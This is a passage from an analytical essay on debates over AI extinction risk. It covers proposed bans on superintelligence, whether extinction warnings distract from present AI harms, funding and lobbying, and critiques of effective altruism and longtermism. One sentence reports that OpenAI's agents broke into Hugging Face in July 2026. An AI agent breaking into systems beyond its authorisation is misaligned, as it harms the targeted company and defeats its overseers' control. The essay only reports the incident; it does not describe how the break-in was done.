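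Torres supports Pigliucci by arguing that an uploaded mind could be duplicated. If both copies were you and one of them died, you would be both alive and dead, which is absurd, so Torres concludes that uploading can't preserve a self. The argument shows at most that two copies can't both be you. A single upload might still be you as long as nobody made a second. Or, as Parfit argued, what matters in survival may be the continuation of your memories and character, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. Still, an unsettled theory of personal identity is not enough to justify an irreversible procedure.

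None of these objections applies to the gentle case, where the children are new people and there is no uploading. In Truthdig, Torres says that we should "value our species as an end in itself". That would explain what is wrong with even a gentle replacement, but it is a further-loss view, close to the "humanism" that Torres has some sympathy for. It also implies that universal childlessness would be a loss, because that too would end the species.

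Torres might answer that replacement expresses contempt, whereas not wanting children doesn't have to. Someone who compares ordinary children to crippled ones is judging the rest of us inferior. That is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's remark, but it doesn't apply to parents who think ordinary people are wonderful and would like their daughter to live for a thousand years.

A humanist also has to say how much a person can change and remain human. *Homo sapiens* has always changed. Farming, to use Vox's example, changed our diet and reshaped our jaws. Torres would allow some gene editing against terrible diseases, so the limit on acceptable change must lie somewhere beyond that. To condemn voluntary replacement, Torres must either give up the claim that voluntary extinction isn't bad or find an objection to replacement that doesn't depend on force, suffering or the loss of the species.

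### A permanent ban

Torres proposes a permanent ban on all efforts to build ASI, which the protest group Stop AI also demands. Torres argues that nobody can keep an ASI under control forever, but this claim rests on Yampolskiy's weak comparison with perpetual motion. Torres also argues that even a controlled ASI would end our species, which doesn't follow unless its controllers want that or allow it. A more modest and stronger argument for the ban is that nobody knows how to control an ASI, and nobody has explained why the rest of us should trust whoever did control it.

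MIRI would stop the same companies. Its demand may be wider at first, because it wants to halt the development of frontier AI systems, including those far short of superintelligence. It also asks governments to install an "off-switch" now, meaning international rules and controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous development later.

The two proposals differ over what the halt is for. Torres doesn't want to buy time for AI safety research, while MIRI, in a footnote, looks forward to the day when such research has succeeded. Casper is closer to Torres, since he would halt that research too. The gap between Torres and MIRI is narrower in practice, because MIRI now puts policy and communications ahead of technical work on alignment.

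A permanent ban is also harder to keep than a temporary one. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Torres says there can be no "perpetual safety device" for AI, and the same reasoning rules out a perpetual ban. But losing control of an ASI would be worse than a ban breaking down, because there might be no second attempt. After a ban broke down, governments might still catch the offenders before they finished building an ASI, and everyone would have had the extra years before the ban failed.

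Supporters of a conditional ban have a different problem because they must specify what would count as proof that ASI is safe and who would judge it. If they set the standard high enough, nobody may ever meet it, and their ban would last as long as Torres's. Until someone claims to have met it, Torres and MIRI could support the same treaty and disagree only about the clause on how to end the ban.

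## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Torres and MIRI both want governments to stop companies from building ASI. Other critics of the AI industry think that warning about extinction is itself harmful. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also cites a Washington Post article from the following week. The article quoted critics who said that people who give these warnings obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

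This complaint combines four claims about the effects of talking about extinction:

1. It makes the public less concerned about present harms.
2. It draws money away from work on those harms.
3. It displaces them in law.
4. It helps companies avoid blame for them.

None of the four claims depends on whether ASI would kill everyone or is a fantasy. Even a real danger can distract people from other harms, as a fire can distract them from a burglary.

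### The harms critics mean

AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, investigates algorithmic discrimination, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the spread of data centres. Critics also often mention surveillance. There were documented cases of all four in 2025.

In May, a federal judge in California allowed job applicants over 40 to pursue a nationwide claim that screening software from the company Workday discriminates against them. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates. In September, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and working conditions.

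The Washington Post found that police in New Orleans had spent two years using automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 facial-recognition cameras, although a city ordinance restricted how they could use the technology. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre near largely Black neighbourhoods with gas turbines that had no air-pollution permits. Campaigners counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs.

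### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

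Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after adjustment.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
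|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

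The headlines about extinction made people take existential harm more seriously, but they didn't consistently make people take present harms less seriously. In February they made people take present harms more seriously. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. In June the estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely among Americans. But the June experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the headlines had a different effect in Britain.

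These experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, which may not be what they would think after years of news coverage. The researchers recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced them for gender and ideology, but that doesn't make the sample representative of either country. More seriously, participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper editor who puts ASI on the front page has to leave another story off it, and readers may never hear about New Orleans. The experiments didn't test this tradeoff, because Hoes and Gilardi gave the extinction group extra stories without taking any away.

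In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further. It says Hoes checked the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms and that the claim "simply is not true", but she checked only one version of it.

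In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, Freire, Nahon and colleagues think the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Institutions have fixed budgets and calendars. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends six on artificial superintelligence, it has four left for hiring software, however worried voters are about their jobs. A few officials can also change an institution's priorities without any change in public opinion.

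In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. This shows that an institution can stop focusing on a present harm. It is weaker evidence that talk of extinction was the cause, because the government explained the change in terms of national security and crime, and the institute's new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse.

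Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. If they are right, campaigns about extinction may be more of a wasted effort than a distraction from other issues.

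### Threats that make good films

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) explain how ASI might still get too much attention. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that makes people treat a leader as having superhuman powers, and Agar and Vilaça apply the idea to dangers. Their main example is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and launches nuclear weapons. They compare it to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered.

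Agar and Vilaça's argument relies on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If we can't increase the total, worrying more about Skynet means worrying less about something else. Agar and Vilaça fear that climate change gets less worry because, to people in rich countries, it mostly looks like bad weather. They say worrying about Skynet also draws attention away from workers losing their jobs to AI and the environmental harm of training it.

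Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of increased worry. An "intrinsic" cause is new evidence about the danger, and an "extrinsic" cause is anything else, such as a film with good actors. The television series *The Last of Us*, about a fungus that infects humans, was an extrinsic cause because it gave viewers no evidence that this could happen. A paper showing that related fungi had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about artificial superintelligence, but they think films explain some of the increase in worry.

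This is a plausible account of how people could come to worry too much, but it doesn't show that they do. To show that, Agar and Vilaça would need to know how much worry ASI deserves, and they say they offer no such analysis. An extrinsic cause can also correct a mistake. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden ice age that no climate scientist expects, made people more concerned about climate change, and they think this was good. A defender of AI safety could say the same about *Terminator*. Films may also reduce worry, since people can easily dismiss a danger they know from the cinema as science fiction.

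The finite pool of worry also constrains societies less than individuals. Agar and Vilaça point out that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying, so a cancer researcher may ignore climate change if enough others are working on it. By the same reasoning, a few thousand people could specialise in ASI without using up anyone else's concern. Hoes and Gilardi's results also don't fit a strict version of the finite pool, because concern about existential harm rose without a consistent fall in concern about present harms. But Elke Weber was writing about attention, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure how much time people spend thinking about each problem.

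Agar and Vilaça think Hollywood has narrowed our ideas of how humanity might go extinct. As a remedy they propose "imagination insurance", in which people from many cultures list possible causes of extinction before anyone decides how much to worry about each. Someone who takes the risk from ASI seriously could accept this advice.

### Money

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that fear of superintelligence redirects resources from concrete harms to imagined ones. As evidence, they say that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, has directed $336 million to the field. The figure comes from a 2023 LessWrong post and is now far too low.

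Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it had committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Among funders of work on present harms, the best comparison is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. It will spend $500 million over five years on areas including labour, democracy, education and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

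| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, by its own count | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| All thirteen AI safety funders, by Manifund's estimates | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |
| Humanity AI, yearly average of its pledge | – | $100 million |

On these figures, AI safety will receive about eighteen times as much as Humanity AI gives in an average year. The gap this year could be larger, since Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026) puts the coalition's first round of grants, in May, at just over $18 million.

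The ratio is only a rough guide. Manifund, which itself funds AI safety, warns that many of its numbers are guesses and that it counts some grants twice. Its total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers a present harm, AI's effects on young people. Humanity AI is only one source of money for work on present harms. Its members also make their own grants, and the table leaves out the unions, newspapers, universities and public regulators that do much of this work. The table also omits what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Still, these omissions would have to be very lopsided to close such a large gap in philanthropic funding.

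A gap in funding between two causes doesn't show that one took money from the other. Critics would need evidence that AI safety's donors would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination or surveillance, and Coefficient Giving's other grants suggest they wouldn't have. GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the global poor, says that Coefficient Giving increased its support this year and set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations. If Coefficient Giving stopped believing in the danger from AI, its AI safety money would more likely go to bednets or pandemic preparedness than to lawsuits against Workday. A critic could reply that malaria is a present harm too, and that AI safety may well be taking money from the poor. But that is a different complaint from the one about discrimination and surveillance, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its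 total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, so it could give more to AI safety without cutting its other grants.

The claim is more plausible for donors who want to do something about AI but haven't decided what, and for researchers choosing a career. A graduate student who could study either biased hiring software or rogue AI may choose the field with more grants. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

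Talk of extinction may also have provoked funders into giving money to work on present harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI as an attempt to reduce developers' control over the technology. The foundations might have acted anyway, but they launched the coalition while money for AI safety was growing fast. We would not expect that if AI safety were depriving work on present harms of funding.

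Some grants are hard to classify as addressing either future risks or present harms. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their makers. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36 million the previous November. Money given out of fear about the future thus helped pay for the investigation of a real attack on a company.

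### Law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is evidence against the claim that concern about extinction displaces present harms in law, since it doesn't deal mainly with catastrophes. It bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and building facial-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. It sets rules for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It also requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. The Act does much less about the environment, mainly requiring companies to document how much energy a model uses.

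The EU's timetable gives critics a better argument. The duties concerning the most powerful models began to apply in August 2025. But in July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until December 2027 and August 2028, so people who face discrimination will wait longer for protection. However, the European Commission had justified the delay by saying that technical standards weren't ready and businesses needed relief, not that extinction was more urgent. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which are both present harms.

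California passed separate laws on catastrophic risks and present harms from AI within a few weeks in 2025. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. The law counts an incident as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't protect job applicants from discrimination. In October he signed a law on companion chatbots. According to Freire and colleagues, it requires operators to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if users could be misled, and to keep reminding children. New state regulations on discrimination by automated hiring systems also took effect that month.

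But in October Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, so California ended the year with a law on catastrophes but without that protection. He objected that the bill placed too broad a burden on businesses, and he had rejected a stronger catastrophe bill in 2024 partly on similar grounds. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that he also criticised the 2024 bill for ignoring smaller, specialised models, and that he signed several bills on deepfakes the same year. He vetoed both bills out of concern for business rather than concern about the other kind of harm.

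In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have blocked laws on hiring software as well as laws on catastrophic risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

Some displacement is still possible, since nobody can observe what legislators would have done if they had never heard of ASI. The few months spent negotiating SB 53 could have been spent on the workers' bill. But the record doesn't fit the stronger claim that legislators deal with extinction instead of present harms.

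### Blame

Loi and colleagues think extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies because the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and lost profits won't matter if AI kills everyone. Funding safety research also lets a company look responsible without answering for the harm it does now.

The argument works only if the warnings don't lead to binding rules. A worldwide ban of the kind MIRI wants would ruin the companies' main business, and even a law making them liable for large accidents could be very expensive for them. The critics' claim therefore depends on how companies respond to proposals for such rules.

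In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and other executives signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". OpenAI had already lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category, as Time reported a few weeks later. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that has more than $100 million and campaigns against strict state regulation of AI. One of its targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on catastrophic risks.

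This record supports the critics' suspicion that some executives' warnings commit them to little. But OpenAI resisted rules about catastrophes too, so the record doesn't support the idea that companies offer to accept rules about extinction in exchange for avoiding rules about present harms. Anthropic, by contrast, whose leaders also warn of catastrophe, publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. We can't tell from a company's warnings how it will lobby, so critics should judge each company by the rules it supports or opposes.

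Companies accused of present harms also have simpler defences that don't involve superintelligence. Workday says its software doesn't make hiring decisions. Google said the dismissed contractors worked for another firm, GlobalLogic, which was responsible for their working conditions. xAI's supporters in Memphis said its turbines were temporary and didn't need permits.

Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about executives' influence. They say that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the risks. They think it would be dangerous for an AI company to frighten the public deliberately, since frightened people ask for more regulation. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and this is a reason to check the article's reasoning. The reasoning on this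 point is sound, although a company might still gain from vague fear that never leads to a law.

The *Nature* editorial also claimed that talk of doom attracts investment by making AI sound all-powerful. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They are probably right about the boom, but they go too far in saying that there is no evidence of any effect, because Altman credits Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

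### Remedies that serve both concerns

Many people who worry about extinction reply that the two sides should be allies because they need the same laws. If independent auditors can inspect a company's models, they can look for racial bias as well as for signs that a model deceives its testers. Employees who are free to speak to regulators can report either problem. A company that has to pay for the harm its products cause has a reason to prevent both.

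Present harms may also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's effects on society and politics can worsen other existential risks even if nobody builds an uncontrollable AGI. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't respond to a threat to its survival. They say longtermists neglect this chain, but it also gives longtermists a reason to support AlgorithmWatch's work, though nobody has estimated how strong each link is.

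Loi and colleagues doubt that an alliance could last, because anyone who multiplies a small risk by trillions of future lives will always rank present harms lower. This objection applies to alliances with strong longtermists, but not to those with people who fear that AI will kill those now alive. Even a strong longtermist can support an audit law, though for a different reason from everyone else.

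The shared remedies don't serve both concerns equally well. Liability works best for present harms, because the people harmed, such as a rejected applicant, can sue. Nobody can sue after an extinction, and damages won't deter a company that expects to be destroyed along with its victims. Liability can reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents that have similar causes.

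Audits can miss present harms if legislators apply them only to the largest models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. These thresholds are sensible ways to find a model that might escape control, but a program that ranks tenants or job applicants can do great harm with a tiny fraction of that computing power. A law that covered all such programs would need many more inspectors, with different skills.

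Inspectors and engineers have limited time, and their work may address only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic text from training data, which may make a model fairer but may do nothing to stop a more capable one from seeking power. The two sides also have reasons to disagree about openness. Researchers who study discrimination often want companies to release their models so that outsiders can examine them, while people who fear catastrophic misuse want companies to withhold the most powerful ones, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

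A pause in building larger models would slow the construction of data centres and so help people in places like Memphis. It would not help the applicants suing Workday or the people the cameras recorded in New Orleans, because the systems that affect them already exist.

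## Who funds the field and who decides for humanity

Any rule about dangerous AI, whether it protects job applicants or the whole species, requires somebody to judge which risks are worth taking. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the people who study human extinction are too few and too alike to make that judgment for everyone. Both worked in the field when they wrote, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call research on global catastrophes vital but warn that the field's methods might increase the danger.

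### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They use the term as people use "capitalism" for very different countries, and don't claim that every researcher holds all three views.

Cremer and Kemp counted citations on Google Scholar in May 2021 to show the approach's influence. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 in total, while the 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas on hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures had 24. Cremer and Kemp admit that the comparison is imperfect, and much of the gap comes from the papers' ages. Bostrom's two papers had about 39 citations per year in print and the newer paper about eight, which reduces the ratio from 44 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Some of the people citing Bostrom were also criticising him.

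Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these beliefs is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, only some of whom are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who responded were men. Neither survey was of existential-risk researchers. Cremer and Kemp say the field is unrepresentative in income, gender, nationality and profession, "as many academic disciplines are", but they give no figures for the field.

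The critics have a stronger argument about definitions. Bostrom counts humanity's failure to ever reach technological maturity, meaning the greatest productivity and control over nature it could achieve, as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without reaching technological maturity would have suffered a disaster of the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Many people would find that absurd, and they could reject it without disputing any facts about nuclear war.

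Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without saying what that potential is. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then decide what to aim for in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it is. This objection is weaker for extinction, which would end nearly every future anyone wants, as they acknowledge. It is strong for a choice such as whether to slow AI down, because a transhumanist may see a long delay as a threat to our potential while someone else may see it as the obvious precaution. Ord recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that hope for what AI could bring influenced that advice.

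Complaints about experts' private standards for risk are older than longtermism. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physics paper from 2000 about fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, objected that scientists chosen by the laboratories were deciding how much risk was acceptable. If an experiment has a one in 50 million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected toll is 160 deaths. Physicists can estimate the chance, but they have no special authority to decide whether the experiment is worth the risk.

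### Putting the risks to a vote

Cremer and Kemp propose four reforms. Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be and which futures are worth having. They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They should adopt newer methods of risk assessment from climate science and disaster studies. Above all, the field should bring in people with different values, and citizens' assemblies should debate its policy recommendations.

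Such an assembly would look very different from the field, which is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the world's population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese, four American and probably no more than one British.

One argument for assemblies is that diverse groups reason better. Cremer and Kemp cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. But in Hong and Page's model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer. The result therefore supports consulting many kinds of expert about how to stop a pandemic. It applies much less to the question of whether to risk a pandemic for some benefit, because people disagree about how much the benefit is worth.

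The better argument is that voters can veto monstrous plans, since they would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation. Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to seize emergency powers, perhaps including the kind of surveillance Bostrom has discussed. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's severity.

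Voters are less reliable at protecting people who can't vote. A majority could accept a danger that will mostly affect their great-grandchildren, and Cremer and Kemp don't explain how an assembly would represent those descendants. Organisers could ask some members to speak for future generations, but those members would have to guess what future people want, as longtermists do. The proposal still improves on leaving the decision to researchers, because a citizen who guesses wrongly shares the consequences with everyone who agreed to the procedure.

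### How the field received the paper

Cremer described the reaction in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers expecting them to be sceptical. She says that she and Kemp lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors, and that some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised leading figures could lose their funding. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether these fears were justified.

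Their employers depended on such donors. By December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million, and Elon Musk had also given it money. The investor Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's centre, and Musk sat on its advisory board.

Several people who controlled grants replied publicly. MacAskill said he was sorry about the two authors' experience and offered to pay for detailed criticism of longtermism. Another grantmaker said the paper would not count against them, and the head of EA Funds said his organisation wanted to fund critiques. Somebody else wrote that whoever had predicted retaliation "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These assurances have some value because critics could later hold the funders to them. But people can censor themselves for fear of a punishment nobody intends, and junior researchers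 may care less about promises than about who gets hired.

Other readers thought the paper was poor. One complained that it took on too much and asserted many of its criticisms without arguing for them. The same reader said funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm, which alarmed other commenters. The bad reviews could be deserved, but the people judging the paper may depend on the donors it criticises, so outsiders can't easily tell which objections are about quality.

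### Crary and unjust institutions

In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), Alice Crary builds on the "institutional critique" of effective altruism, which economists and political theorists had already made. According to this critique, effective altruist donors prefer simple measures with results they can soon count, so they tend to neglect organised efforts to change the institutions that keep producing the suffering. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had said that the movement "leaves everything just as it is", a charge that Scott Alexander quotes in *Beware Systemic Change* (2015).

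Crary's example is the 2019 ratings from Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that ranks charities for effectiveness. Of the eight highly rated charities that worked on farmed animals, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and only two focused on replacing it. She thinks such ratings can strengthen the industry, but admits that the welfare reforms may reduce pain and could even hasten the end of factory farming. The ratings alone therefore can't show whether the approach does harm.

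She finds the same limits in longtermism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she says that when MacAskill and Ord discuss climate change, they consider clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave the economic system as it is.

Effective altruists answer that they don't oppose changing institutions if that does the most good. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and in conflict with the movement's core commitments. He points out that effective altruists already support work on existential risk, which has a low chance of success but a huge potential payoff, so they can't dismiss political reform merely because it is unlikely to succeed. He adds that reform takes years and so mostly helps people other than those whom bednets would save today, which means critics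 can't demand it out of respect for today's poor if those people would go without help as a result.

Crary replies that effective altruism's method is at fault, not just its choice of charities. She thinks nobody can recognise injustice from a detached "point of view of the universe", because recognising it requires a feeling for history and for what oppressed people have been through. If so, effective altruists can't repair their method by adding social movements to what they measure. She may well be right that a detached observer would miss a lot. But a donor who fully understands the history of a country's land laws still has to choose between paying for a lawsuit and paying for a clinic, and will want to know what each is likely to achieve.

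Another version of the critique concerns coordination. Suppose a thousand people have $1,000 each, and a campaign for land reform would do far more good than bednets if at least 600 of them supported it. Anyone who expects the others to buy bednets will do the most good by buying bednets too, so the campaign never happens. Alexander Dietz argued against effective altruism using a problem of this kind, in which people who each act for the best do badly as a group. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi finds Dietz's argument less promising than it looks and proposes a different one.

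In practice, a very large foundation can solve the problem by paying for the whole campaign. That should worry Crary (2024) more, because she also objects to the power of such foundations and complains that effective altruism shapes policy with little accountability. If its donors took her advice and funded political change, they would shape policy even more. She could consistently ask them to give money to existing movements and let those movements decide how to spend it, but few donors readily give up that control.

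### FTX and the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2012 MacAskill advised an undergraduate named Sam Bankman-Fried to make a lot of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his fortune peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion, according to New Humanist. MacAskill and other longtermists advised FTX's charity, the Future Fund. According to Crary, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised, and about $7 million to other projects at organisations connected with him.

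FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and people who had planned their work around its grants didn't know whether they would be paid or have to return money they had already spent. In March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

The grants would have been a problem even if FTX had been honest, because the same small circle was advising the donor and receiving the money. Eleven months before the collapse, Cremer had called in a forum post for the movement to rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers and make its funding decisions transparent. In her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she calls existential risk a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". Her reforms would have reduced the damage to the movement, but they probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud, which FTX's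 professional investors also missed.

Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked whether the FTX affair held lessons for moral philosophers. New Humanist argues that it showed the pitfalls of relying on expected value. Bankman-Fried took the idea unusually far. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

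Most people would refuse that bet, which is a good reason to doubt that we should always maximise expected value, and it was just as good a reason before FTX. Longtermists who accept limits on risk or on dishonest means can condemn what he did without contradicting themselves. Cremer doesn't regard longtermism or utilitarianism as the main cause of his conduct, according to a reader's summary of her article under Griffes's forum post about it (2023).

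The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 for different reasons. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from raising money and hiring staff in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute blamed administrative obstacles. It still had willing donors, so its closure shows that a rich patron can't keep a university institute open against the university's wishes.

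Critics of donor power might find it reassuring that a philosophy faculty, rather than a billionaire, made the final decision to close Bostrom's institute. But the faculty is also a small, unelected group. It did so without finding an error in Bostrom's arguments, and the millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy were not evidence that those arguments were sound.

### How AI safety helped to found the laboratories

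Critics also accuse the AI safety field of helping to start the race it now warns against, and the connections between the two are substantial.

DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised. Thiel and Tallinn became two of the company's first backers. Shane Legg, one of the three founders, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

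That purchase worried Musk, who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the same year and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman wrote to him in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised it $30 million and received a seat on its board.

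Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, having left partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million, most of it from the fortune that soon turned out to depend on fraud.

Fear of superintelligence motivated some founders, and people who shared that fear supplied early money. Their money mattered most at the beginning. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, over thirty times what Open Philanthropy had promised.

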